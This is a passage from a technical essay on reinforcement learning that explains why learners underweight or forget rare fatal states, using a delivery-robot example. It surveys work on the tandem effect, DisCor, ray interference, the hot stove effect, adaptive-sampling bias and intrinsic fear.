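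Training only on the later, more expert half of the data hurt performance because it covered fewer ways of doing the task. Data from an agent that sought out unfamiliar states helped, as did a little first-hand experience. With 10% of its own data, the passive agent's performance recovered to about the active agent's level. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect data only when its world model did much worse on its own test runs than on the stored data. The agent needed 5.67% of its own data on average, and between 0.5% and 9.8% in four tasks they report individually. The lowest figure came from a simplified Space Invaders, where the passive agent could already solve the task and learned faster than the active one. The tandem effect is common, but its size depends on the task. Where it is large, the remedy is for the learner to make some mistakes of its own, but a machine that one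 mistake can destroy may be unable to collect even 6% of its own data safely.

### How acting on an overestimate corrects it

In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the missing element *corrective feedback*. If an agent rates an action too highly, it tries the action, observes the true reward and lowers its estimate. It therefore gathers data where its mistakes would affect its behaviour.

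After many safe trips, the delivery robot's estimate for the shortcut is close to 2, so it keeps taking the shortcut. It falls after about 1,000 trips on average, and the reward of −10,000 then moves the estimate a tenth of the way down, to about −998. If someone lifts the robot out, it will prefer the detour from then on. The new estimate is much too low, since the true value is about −8, but only random exploration can correct it, because the robot otherwise takes the route with the highest estimate. If nobody can lift the robot out, it never gets to use the new estimate.

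Correction works here because each target is a reward the robot really received. With bootstrapping, the target contains another estimate, which may be wrong. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states, with one root, two middle states and four leaves. The agent chooses to go left or right at the root and the middle states. At a leaf, it receives a reward and the episode ends. The states form two groups, and the function approximator ties together the estimates within each group, so updating one state's estimate also changes the others in its group.

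Each episode passes through the root, one middle state and one leaf. If the agent spreads its choices evenly, four episodes update the root four times, each middle state twice and each leaf once. But rewards enter only at the leaves, and every estimate higher up depends on the estimates below it. Suppose the root and one of the leaves are in the same group. Updates to the root then disturb that leaf's estimate four times for every time a reward corrects it. The wrong leaf estimate becomes part of the target for the middle state above, which passes the error up to the root. More visits to the root do not help, because they fit its estimate more closely to a wrong target.

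Updating the states in the right order can solve the problem. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, describes updating the leaves first, then the middle states, then the root. Each target is then correct before anything depends on it, and the agent easily learns the right values. An agent that follows its policy instead collects the most data at the root and the least at the leaves.

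Kumar and colleagues also prove that in some environments with $2^H$ states, Q-learning on the agent's own data, fresh or replayed, needs a number of update rounds that grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$, if it converges at all. This holds even when the learner has access to every transition and the function approximator can represent the right answer almost perfectly. For $H = 100$, $\gamma^{-H}$ is about 38,000 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only 2.7 when it is 0.99. The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not that they are common.

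In experiments on small problems, the researchers again supplied every transition and varied only how much weight each one received. Weighting transitions by how often the current policy visited them could leave the estimates permanently wrong. Replayed data led to this less often, but training could still become unstable after the agent had reached nearly the best possible return. In one run with bootstrapped targets, errors in the states the agent visited most tended to *grow* for long stretches of training. DisCor, their proposed remedy, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. It raised final success rates by about 50% over a standard method on several robotic manipulation tasks.

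The tandem experiments show how badly a learner can do without corrective feedback, and the tree shows that a learner may not get that feedback even when it gathers its own data. A rare disaster at the end of a long path is much like a leaf of the tree, because the agent seldom updates its estimate there and the estimates for all the states on the way depend on it.

### Ray interference

The loop between behaviour and data can also slow learning even when no estimate is wrong. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied agents that must learn several things at once and that get more useful data about whatever they already do well.

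The smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, action 2 earns 1 in situation 2, and the other choices earn nothing. $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the agent's probabilities of choosing the rewarded action in situations 1 and 2. The policy has one adjustable number for each situation and a third that both share. Raising the shared number makes action 1 more likely in both situations, which raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$.

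The agent learns only from rewarded actions. In situation 1 it earns a reward with probability $J_1$, so when $J_1$ is near 0 it has almost nothing to learn from. When $J_1$ is near 1, it has almost nothing left to learn. The strength of the learning signal works out as $x_1 = J_1(1-J_1)$, and likewise $x_2 = J_2(1-J_2)$. For very small learning steps, averaged over all the randomness, performance changes at exactly these rates:

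$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2x_1^2 - x_1x_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2x_2^2 - x_1x_2.$$

The squared term is what the agent gains from practising that situation. The term $x_1x_2$ is the damage done through the shared number.

Suppose the agent starts with $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.1$. Then $x_1 = 0.25$ and $x_2 = 0.09$, so $J_1$ rises at about 0.10 while $J_2$ falls at about 0.006. The agent gets worse at its weaker skill because it is getting better at the stronger one. Schaul and colleagues call this "winner-take-all". If a teacher named the right action every time, as in supervised learning, the learning signal would no longer contain the factor $J$. From the same starting point, $J_2$ would rise at about 0.12 and $J_1$ at 0.025, so the weaker skill would catch up.

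Once the agent has mastered situation 1, the interference fades and it can start improving in situation 2, but by then it hardly ever acts correctly there. This causes a *plateau*, a long period with almost no improvement. Progress is slowest where $J_1 + J_2 = 1$, where total performance rises at a rate of $2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$. This rate is 0.125 when both probabilities are 0.5, but about 0.0002, or roughly 640 times slower, when they are 0.99 and 0.01. An agent with exactly $J_1 = 1$ and $J_2 = 0$ would never improve, although it fails in half of the situations.

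In simulations that started from low performance, 20% of runs passed through a point where the rate was $10^{-5}$ or less. With eight situations, most runs learned a few together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before. The problem disappeared when the situations shared no parameters, or when the agent gathered its data by acting entirely at random. A smaller amount of randomness also helps, because an agent that takes 10% of its actions at random will sometimes earn a reward even for a skill it has lost completely.

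Schaul and colleagues caution that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus. A certain kind of supervised network can also produce similar plateaus, so a plateau does not prove ray interference.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. They used GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another, so the update is zero if every answer is wrong. They trained a model on 256 hard mathematics problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones. The model improved faster at first on the mixture, but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone. When shown the opening of a human-written solution, the model got some answers right, and what it learned from them carried over to the same problems without the hint.

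Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that training raised a model's average accuracy in mathematics but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. After about 300 steps, it was less likely than the original model to get at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. They attribute this to training on the model's own samples, which favours problems it could already solve. According to the theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mixture of difficulties leads to long plateaus when the jumps in difficulty are large, but when the steps are moderate, progress on one level helps the model start on the next.

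### Evidence that the effect can be small

A recent paper reports contrary evidence. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the Liu and Tang who named the curse of horizon) study how a trained policy would differ if one sample had been missing from its training data. The sample has an *optimisation effect*, because it changed the network's parameters and every later update started from the changed values. It also has a *sampling effect*, because the changed parameters led the agent to gather different data afterwards.

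The agent trains with PPO, which works in rounds. In each round, the current policy gathers a buffer of data and the learner then makes several updates on it. Let $\Delta$ be the rate at which the parameters change as the sample's weight is reduced. Immediately after the update that used the sample, $\Delta$ is the learning rate $\eta$ divided by the batch size $b$, times the gradient of the loss on that sample. In a later round, let $\Delta_0$ be its value at the start and $\Delta_j$ its value after update $j$. Then

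$$\Delta_j = A_j\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0.$$

The matrix $A$ carries the optimisation effect. It equals $I - \frac{\eta}{b}H$, where $H$ adds up the second derivatives of the loss over the batch, and it tracks how a slightly different starting point alters the result of an update on the same data. The matrix $B$ carries the sampling effect:

$$B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x} \nabla \ell(x)\,\nabla \log P(x)^{\top}.$$

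For each later sample $x$ in the batch, $\nabla \log P(x)$ measures how changing the parameters would alter the chance of gathering $x$. $\nabla\ell(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, which determines how $x$ changes the parameters. $B$ multiplies $\Delta_0$, the change at the start of the round, because the policy at that point gathers all the round's data. Setting $B$ to zero leaves only the optimisation effect.

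To test the method, the researchers trained agents for two consecutive rounds on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking tasks. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, they retrained 32 times without that subset, gathering new data with the changed policy. The scores below are rank correlations between the predicted and observed effects of removal, so 1 would be a perfect ranking.

| Prediction method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
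|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn (ignores later training) | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the sampling effect made practically no difference. Liu and colleagues also prove that the relative size of the sampling effect has an upper bound that can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided the losses are smooth, the data change smoothly and the learning rate shrinks. They used the optimisation effect alone to predict which samples were harmful. By discarding those samples, they matched the performance of standard training with 42.8% fewer rounds of data gathering on average.

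This doesn't contradict the tandem experiments, in which Ostrovski and colleagues stopped a learner from gathering any data. Liu and colleagues only removed some samples from a learner that went on gathering its own data and could still correct its mistakes. Individual samples may have little effect on the later data even when it matters a great deal that the learner gathers its own.

The scores also compare two sets of predictions rather than measuring the two effects. Correlations near 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. The method approximates $\nabla \log P$ by the change in the policy's action probabilities. This omits any change in which *states* the agent reaches, the part of the shift that matters most near a fatal state. With only two rounds, a sample from the first can influence how just one later batch of data is gathered, so the loop's effects have no time to build up.

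The paper reports an exception in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent must cross ice without falling into a hole. The correlation there was 0.687 with both effects and 0.461 with the optimisation effect alone, though the second figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.161. The researchers link the difference to a higher learning rate and a less sharply curved loss, but they did not test whether the holes contributed. They say that a small sampling effect "need not hold universally" and leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

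The test provides little evidence about rare fatal states. In the paper's training settings for Ant and HalfCheetah, a round has 4,096 steps. An accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance per step would appear in about 4% of rounds and add nothing to the sum in $B$ in the rest. The test also measures the average effect of removing thousands of random samples, and this average could be small even if one of the samples had a very large effect.

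The delivery robot's first fall is such a sample. If the record of the fall is kept, the estimate for the shortcut drops to −998, and the robot, once someone has lifted it out, will gather almost all its later data on the detour. If the record is deleted before the update, the estimate stays near 2, and the robot gathers almost all its later data on the shortcut until it falls again. RL-IF's derivatives could not predict this change, because they describe small, smooth changes in behaviour and the robot switches abruptly between routes.

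## Why rare fatal states are missing from the data

The delivery robot's first fall would change almost all of its later behaviour, but only if the fall happens and the learner receives the record. Neither is likely for a fatal state. The accident may be too rare to appear in the data, it may happen only after several moves that the robot seldom makes, or it may destroy the record along with the robot. A neural network still produces an estimate for states where it has no data, and that estimate can make a fatal state look attractive.

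### Rare accidents

Each trip along the shortcut ends safely with probability 0.999, so the chance of $n$ trips without a fall is $0.999^n$. This is 90% after 100 trips, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. If the robot has not fallen, its average recorded reward is exactly 2, and its data are the same as it would have collected in a building with no lift shaft.

A long safe record is evidence that falls are rare, but not necessarily that they are rare enough to justify taking the shortcut. If the chance of a fall were above $3/n$, the probability of $n$ safe trips in a row would be below about 5%. By that standard, 1,000 safe trips rule out only chances above about 0.003. But the shortcut is worse than the detour whenever the chance of a fall, $p$, exceeds about 0.0001, where the shortcut's expected reward, $2 - 10{,}002p$, equals the detour's reward of 1. The robot would need about 30,000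 safe trips to show that the shortcut was better, or about three million if the designers scored a fall at −1,000,000.

The same arithmetic limits anyone who looks for a rare event by drawing ordinary samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that extremely improbable responses are hard to observe by sampling complete responses from a language model. Researchers with a simulator can deliberately make rare events more common, but a robot in a real building encounters them only as often as they happen on its trips.

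### Accidents behind several wrong moves

In the shortcut example, chance decides whether the robot falls. A fatal state can also be rare because the agent seldom does what leads there. Suppose a second shaft lies at the end of a passage with five doors, and at each door the robot prefers to turn back. If it has two actions and explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it goes through any given door with probability 0.05. It reaches the shaft only by making the wrong choice five times in a row, which has a probability of

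$$0.05^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about once in 3.2 million attempts.

The robot collects less data the closer it gets to the shaft. Out of 3.2 million attempts, about 160,000 get past the first door, 8,000 past the second, 400 past the third and 20 past the fourth, and one reaches the shaft. The robot therefore learns a lot about the first door but has almost no data about the last. If it explores less, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it reaches the shaft about once in 320 billion attempts.

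The five doors protect the robot as long as it prefers to turn back, but learning can change that preference. If updates to a shared network make "go on" the higher-rated action at all five doors, the robot goes through each with probability 0.95 and reaches the shaft on 77% of attempts. It may never have seen the shaft before, and it would have had at most a few dozen records from beyond the fourth door to learn of the danger from.

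### Records that do not survive

If 1,000 robots each take the original shortcut up to 1,000 times, and nobody lifts out the ones that fall, on average 368 finish all their trips and 632 end up in the shaft. The records of the robots still working then contain 368,000 trips and just as many visits to the danger state beside the shaft, all without a fall.

More trips would not fix this. If somebody lifted the robot out after every fall, then after 10,000 trips its records would almost certainly include a fall. But if the robot has only one life, its records never include a fall while it can still learn, because the fall ends the record. Its average reward for the shortcut is 2 whether the chance of falling is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The danger affects only the record's likely length, and the average reward does not depend on length.

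Somebody who knew how many robots had set out could still estimate the risk from the number missing. If 632 of 1,000 have disappeared after up to 1,000 trips each, the chance of a fall must be about 0.001 per trip. A robot that counts only its own rewards doesn't have this information.

### Values filled in from similar states

With function approximation, the estimate for a state the robot has never visited comes from what the model learned about similar-looking states.

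Suppose the robot can pass the shaft at different distances, and passing closer shortens the trip and earns slightly more. Its records show rewards of 1.7 at three metres from the edge, 1.8 at two metres and 1.9 at one metre. A straight line through these points gives 2.0 at the edge and 2.1 one metre beyond it, where there is no floor. The records are correct and the line fits them perfectly, but they contain no sign that the trend stops at the edge, so the robot rates a point in mid-air higher than every place it has been.

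A robot that acts on this estimate will go straight to the fatal state, even without random exploration, and only the fall would correct the estimate.

Extrapolation can also protect the robot. If the records included a fall, the model might lower its estimates for the whole area around the shaft, and the robot would keep well away. Whether sharing parameters makes a learner safer may therefore depend on whether its records include the accident.

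### The hot stove effect

So far, missing data have made the robot too optimistic, but research on how people and organisations learn describes the opposite bias. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. They called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

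This happens because the learner corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. Suppose the robot can also use a goods lift, which gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average is 2, so the lift is better than the detour. If the first few trips happen to give 4, the robot keeps using the lift, and the extra data lowers its estimate towards 2. If they give 0, the robot goes back to the detour and gets more data about the lift only when it explores at random, so the underestimate can last indefinitely.

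Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which the learner never abandons the option. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive, but only once more if it is negative. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more payoffs averaging 0 pull the overall average down to about $2/12$, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more payoff leaves the overall average at about $-2/3$. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

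Denrell proves that the average is too low for any payoff distribution, provided a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The result also holds for learners that give recent payoffs more weight, as the delivery robot does, if their first guess was right on average. The bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found a strong form of the effect in epsilon-greedy exploration. In their simplest case, one action always pays 0 and the other pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have the same average payoff. Yet if the exploration rate shrinks towards zero slowly enough that exploration never stops, the probability that the learner picks the safe action approaches 1.

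Whether the learner gambles depends on the running total of what the gamble has paid. While the total is above zero, the learner gambles on nearly every round, so the total changes quickly and soon drops below zero. The learner then gambles only when it explores, so the total takes a long time to climb back. The total is therefore negative most of the time, and the learner prefers the safe action. In simulations, this preference persisted for a long time even when the gamble was strictly better.

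Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. One gives more weight to a reward if the learner was unlikely to choose that action at the time. The other adds a bonus to each action's average reward. The bonus is larger for actions the learner has tried less often, and infinite for those it has never tried. This bonus makes the learner neutral about risk in a game of small wins and losses, but it would be disastrous for a robot at the edge of a lift shaft, because it favours stepping off, which the robot has never tried.

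Denrell and March had already noted that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory protect against the hot stove effect by making a learner more willing to try risky and new things. They also noted that the same features make the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

Some evidence of the effect comes from outside the laboratory. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* describes a study by the finance researchers Dittmar and Duchin, which found that chief executives and finance chiefs who had worked at a firm that went bankrupt or suffered another financial shock later held less debt and invested less. The effect depends on these managers having had a bad experience and kept working afterwards. A learner can become too cautious about common, survivable harms in this way, while remaining too bold about a fatal one that it hasn't met.

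### Are the averages too low or too high?

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version of the effect for a learner that repeatedly uses past results to choose which of several options to sample. Each option's expected sample average is at or below its true mean if two conditions hold. First, raising an option's average, with everything else unchanged, never makes the learner less likely to choose it. Second, when the learner doesn't choose an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. Epsilon-greedy and several other common methods meet both conditions.

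Their smallest example has two options that each either succeed (1) or fail (0). The learner tries each once and gives the third trial to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tie. With success probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the bias in option 1's average is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2.$$

If both probabilities are 0.5, option 1's expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. All of the bias comes from the case in which option 1 fails and option 2 succeeds, because option 1 is then not tried again and its average stays at 0.

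In simulations with five options, whose true means ranged from 0.25 to 1, the bias after 40 rounds was −0.27 for epsilon-greedy and −0.37 for a purely greedy learner, which always chose the option with the highest average. Over long runs, the bias nearly disappeared for epsilon-greedy, but the purely greedy learner could stay stuck because it never went back to options it had given up.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that this result applies only to an option picked in advance and examined at a time fixed in advance. People often stop an experiment when the results look good, or report only the option that did best, and both push averages up. If someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and records the share of heads, the expected share is 0.69. They also studied lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches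 for the best option, stops once it has sampled one option far more than the rest, and reports that option. They proved that the average it reports is always too high in expectation.

For a single option $k$, they give an exact formula for the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the sample average, $\mu_k$ the true mean and $N_k$ the number of samples. The covariance is positive if high averages tend to go with large samples, and then the bias is negative. When the sampler stops on good news, as with the coin, high averages go with small samples and the bias is positive.

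### When most learners are wrong in the same direction

Bias is the average error over many learners, so most of them may overestimate a value even when the bias is negative. A negative bias therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular learner will err on the side of caution. Suppose that many robots each set out to take the shortcut 100 times, and that the shortcut's true value is −8. The table shows what their records contain under three arrangements.

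| After a fall | Robots whose record shows an average of 2 | Mean of the recorded averages |
|---|---|---|
| Someone lifts the robot out and it carries on with the shortcut | 90% | −8 |
| Someone lifts the robot out and it never takes the shortcut again | 90% | −49 |
| Nobody lifts the robot out and its record is lost | all that remain | 2 |

In the first arrangement, the number of trips doesn't depend on the results, so the averages are unbiased. Even so, no robot's estimate is close to the shortcut's true value of −8. Nine robots in ten overestimate it by ten points, while a robot with exactly one fall has an average of −98. These very low averages balance the overestimates.

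The second arrangement adds the hot stove effect. A robot that falls on its twentieth trip stops there, with an average of about −498, because it has few safe trips to offset the fall. Robots with low averages have short records, so the formula of Shin and colleagues gives a negative bias, of −41 here. The mean over all the robots is far too pessimistic, but the nine in ten that have not fallen still have an average of 2 and would choose the shortcut again.

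If the falls destroy the records, the bias becomes positive, and the surviving agents all reach the same wrong answer. Nie and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because it assumes every run is counted, including those that went badly.

The shape of the payoffs determines which mistake most learners make. The normal distribution in Denrell's example is symmetric, so a first impression is as likely to be too low as too high. Learners correct the high ones more often, so most end up too pessimistic. Denrell shows that this can happen even to learners who apply probability perfectly and whose beliefs are right on average. The shortcut's payoffs, by contrast, are *negatively skewed*, with frequent small gains and a rare large loss, so most first impressions are too high and stay too high until the loss occurs. Denrell's earlier paper, *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), similarly shows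 that a learner may come to prefer a sure thing to an equally good gamble when payoffs are symmetric, but may come to seek risk when they are negatively skewed.

### Decisions from experience

People make the same mistake when they learn about a gamble by trying it. *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice* describes an experiment that Hertwig, Barron and colleagues first published in 2004. Fifty students read a full description of two gambles before choosing between them. Another fifty saw only two boxes on a screen, one for each gamble. Each click on a box drew one payoff from its gamble, and the students could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

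One of the six problems resembles the lift shaft. The students had to choose between losing 3 for certain and a gamble that lost 32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise lost nothing. The gamble is slightly worse on average, at −3.2. Of the students who read the description, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. The rate was higher among those who clicked because, as the table of results shows, ten of the 25 never saw the loss of 32, and all ten chose the gamble. Of the 15 who saw it at least once, eight chose the gamble.

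The students drew a median of only 15 times per problem across both boxes. Over all six problems, 44% of the sampling sequences did not include the rare event, and 78% of the students saw it less often than its probability would suggest. They chose sensibly given what they had seen, picking the gamble with the better average in their own sample 74% of the time, but they picked the gamble that was actually better only 44% of the time.

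Hertwig and colleagues explain that a rare event can be under-represented in most samples even though its frequency is right on average. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a one-in-ten event, about 285 will see it twice, which is the expected number. About 392 will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three or more times. The last group is smaller than the second, but its surplus makes up for the second group's shortage, much as the few robots with very low averages balance the rest.

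Along with small samples, recent draws influenced the students' choices. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Giving extra weight to recent results also reduces the influence of rare events, since the latest result is usually a common one.

Psychologists disagree about how much sampling error explains people's underweighting of rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that it doesn't explain all of it. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the difference between choices made from experience and choices made from description reversed once they controlled for biases in the samples. The dispute matters less for a machine, because even a program with perfect memory and arithmetic would have chosen the gamble if its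 sample contained no loss.

A newer experiment, reported in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), almost entirely removed the sampling problem. People and language models chose between two options 100 times. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky option paid 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, an average of −0.1. After every round, participants saw what both options had paid, so they still saw the risky option's outcomes when they avoided it, which ruled out the hot stove effect. The chance of no −10 in 100 rounds was about 1 in 38,000.

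People still took the risky option 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, took it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers presented the history. The models relied heavily on the latest result. The rule "choose whatever paid more last round" matched 81% to 98% of their choices, compared with 67% of people's. The risky option pays more in nine rounds out of ten, so the rule usually selects it. Newer models may behave differently.

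In this experiment, the loss appeared several times in the learners' data. People were most likely to take the gamble again three rounds after a loss, and then became warier for a while. The models avoided the gamble for one round after a loss and then mostly went back to it, even when every new prompt listed all the earlier losses.

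## How a learner forgets dangers it has learned to avoid

Suppose somebody lifts the delivery robot out of the shaft after its fall, and the record of the fall goes into its replay buffer. The robot now has the information it needs to stay out of the shaft. Yet learners in this position often return to the danger later, because avoiding it changes their training data.

### The forgetting cycle

A robot that always takes the shortcut falls about once in 1,000 trips, so a buffer of its last 10,000 trips contains about ten falls. Once the robot prefers the detour and explores on one trip in ten, it falls only about once in 20,000 trips. The old falls leave the buffer within 10,000 trips, and from then on the buffer contains no falls about 61% of the time. Without falls in the data to hold it down, the shortcut's estimated value can drift back up. If it passes the detour's, the robot returns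 to the shortcut and keeps using it until the next fall, when the cycle starts again.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) describes this cycle and argues that a bigger buffer does not break it. Suppose the robot keeps every record and fell ten times in its first 10,000 trips. After ten million trips with no further falls, those ten make up one record in a million. If each update uses 32 random records, a fall turns up about once in 31,000 updates, and the updates in between can undo its effect. An on-policy learner is even worse off, because it discards its records after each round of updates.

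### Why a table remembers and a network forgets

In a table, each action's estimate has its own entry, which changes only when the robot takes that action. After the fall, the shortcut's entry is about −998, and detour trips don't change it. Because this robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, 66 safe shortcut trips in a row would raise the entry above 1, and the robot would then prefer the shortcut again. So even a table can forget a danger if it gives recent results extra weight, but only if the robot goes back to the dangerous place.

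A neural network can forget a danger it has learned to avoid, because its estimates share parameters. In a minimal example, the estimate for the shortcut is $c + s$ and the estimate for the detour is $c + d$, so they share $c$. Before the fall, $c = 0$, $s = 2$ and $d = 1$. The fall lowers the shortcut's estimate by about 1,000, and an ordinary gradient update splits this drop equally between $c$ and $s$. The shortcut's estimate is now −998 and the detour's is −499. The robot therefore takes the detour, and over the next trips the reward of 1 raises the detour's estimate by 500, back to 1. Half of that rise comes from $c$, so the shortcut's estimate also rises by 250, to about −748. This reverses a quarter of the drop caused by the fall, even though the robot has not gone near the shaft again.

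The drift in this example stops once the detour's estimate is right. In a long task with bootstrapped targets, the targets keep moving, so the updates continue and the estimates for unvisited states can keep drifting. Researchers call the loss of earlier learning through later training *catastrophic forgetting*. The word "catastrophic" refers to how much the network loses, not to any accident.

### Adventure Seeker

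Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a slope that rises to the right. The state is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to its position, so higher ground gives more reward. A player who passes either end of the slope falls off, which ends the episode.

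The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of learner that Mnih and colleagues used for Atari games, soon finds a good policy and avoids falling. With more training, it collapses into always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the slope to the edge in about 50 turns. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward, which rises all the way to the edge. Once the data no longer include falls, they resemble the records of the robot that earned more the closer it passed to the shaft.

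The DQN behaved similarly in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

A larger penalty would not prevent this forgetting, because once the record of a fall has left the buffer, its score no longer affects training, however large it is. If the designers scored a fall at −1,000,000 instead of −10,000, the estimate for the shortcut would drop much further and might take longer to recover, but it could still recover. Lipton and colleagues make this point about DQNs, and the human-intervention experiments described below test it directly.

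### Intrinsic fear

Their own remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network with its own data. This *fear model* estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow a given state within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When a catastrophe occurs, the states within the fear radius before it go into a danger buffer, and the episode's earlier states go into a safe buffer. Each update of the fear model draws half its examples from each buffer, so danger states make up half of its training data however rare catastrophes have become.

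The main learner trains as usual, except that its target includes a penalty:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

Here $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, $F(s')$ is the fear model's output for that state, and the *fear factor* $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is $r - \lambda$. The penalty applies each time the learner trains on a move into a danger state, including moves that ended safely. The researchers raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

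Drawing half the examples from each buffer can push the fear score far above the true chance of a fall. Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortcut 1,000 times and falls once, with a fear radius of one step. The danger buffer contains only the corridor, while the safe buffer is about half corridor and half depot. A classifier that fitted these samples perfectly would give the corridor a fear score of $1/(1+0.5)$, or 0.67, although the true chance of a fall is 0.001. If the robot then makes 9,000 detour trips, the corridor's share of the safe buffer drops to about 5% and its score rises to 0.95. Avoiding the corridor now strengthens the warning instead of erasing it, but such an inflated score may also keep the robot away from places that are worth the risk.

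Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this cost. Let $R$ be a policy's long-run average reward per step, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the original rewards and $\pi_F$ the best policy under the penalised ones. If $\pi^*$ is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, then

$$R(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon \;\le\; R(\pi_F) \;\le\; R(\pi^*).$$

The penalties lower the score of $\pi^*$ by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, so the best policy for the penalised rewards scores at least $R(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon$ under those rewards. Removing the penalties can only raise that policy's score.

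With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used for Atari games, and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40, so the same $\epsilon$ would allow a loss of 0.4, a large part of the highest possible reward of 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a good policy has almost no reason to go near the danger. It also describes the best policies under each set of rewards, and a learner may not find those policies.

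A second theorem allows for an imperfect fear model and shows that the loss caused by the model's errors shrinks as its training set grows. The theorem assumes that the training examples come from the states the resulting policy visits. In an appendix, the researchers add a term for the change in the distribution of visited states from one policy to the next. The fear model therefore has the same problem as the learner it protects, because its training distribution shifts when the policy changes.

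In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, the fear radius mattered. With a radius of five steps, some runs survived for millions of steps while others had many failures. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only during the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling, so the researchers widened the radius to 20.

In three Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than plain DQNs in all three. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the plain DQNs. The largest gain came in Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road. The plain DQN earned nothing there in a few thousand episodes, so it had no successful behaviour to forget, and the fear penalty probably helped by guiding the agent's first learning.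 The two small tasks therefore give much better evidence about forgetting than the Atari games.

### Which records to replay

A simpler alternative to a fear model is to train on the accidents more often. Lipton and colleagues tested this on their small tasks by sampling catastrophic states preferentially, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the learner seems to need the notion of a danger zone. In Cart-Pole, the last step before the pole drops comes too late to be useful, and repeating it teaches the learner little about the mistake that caused the fall.

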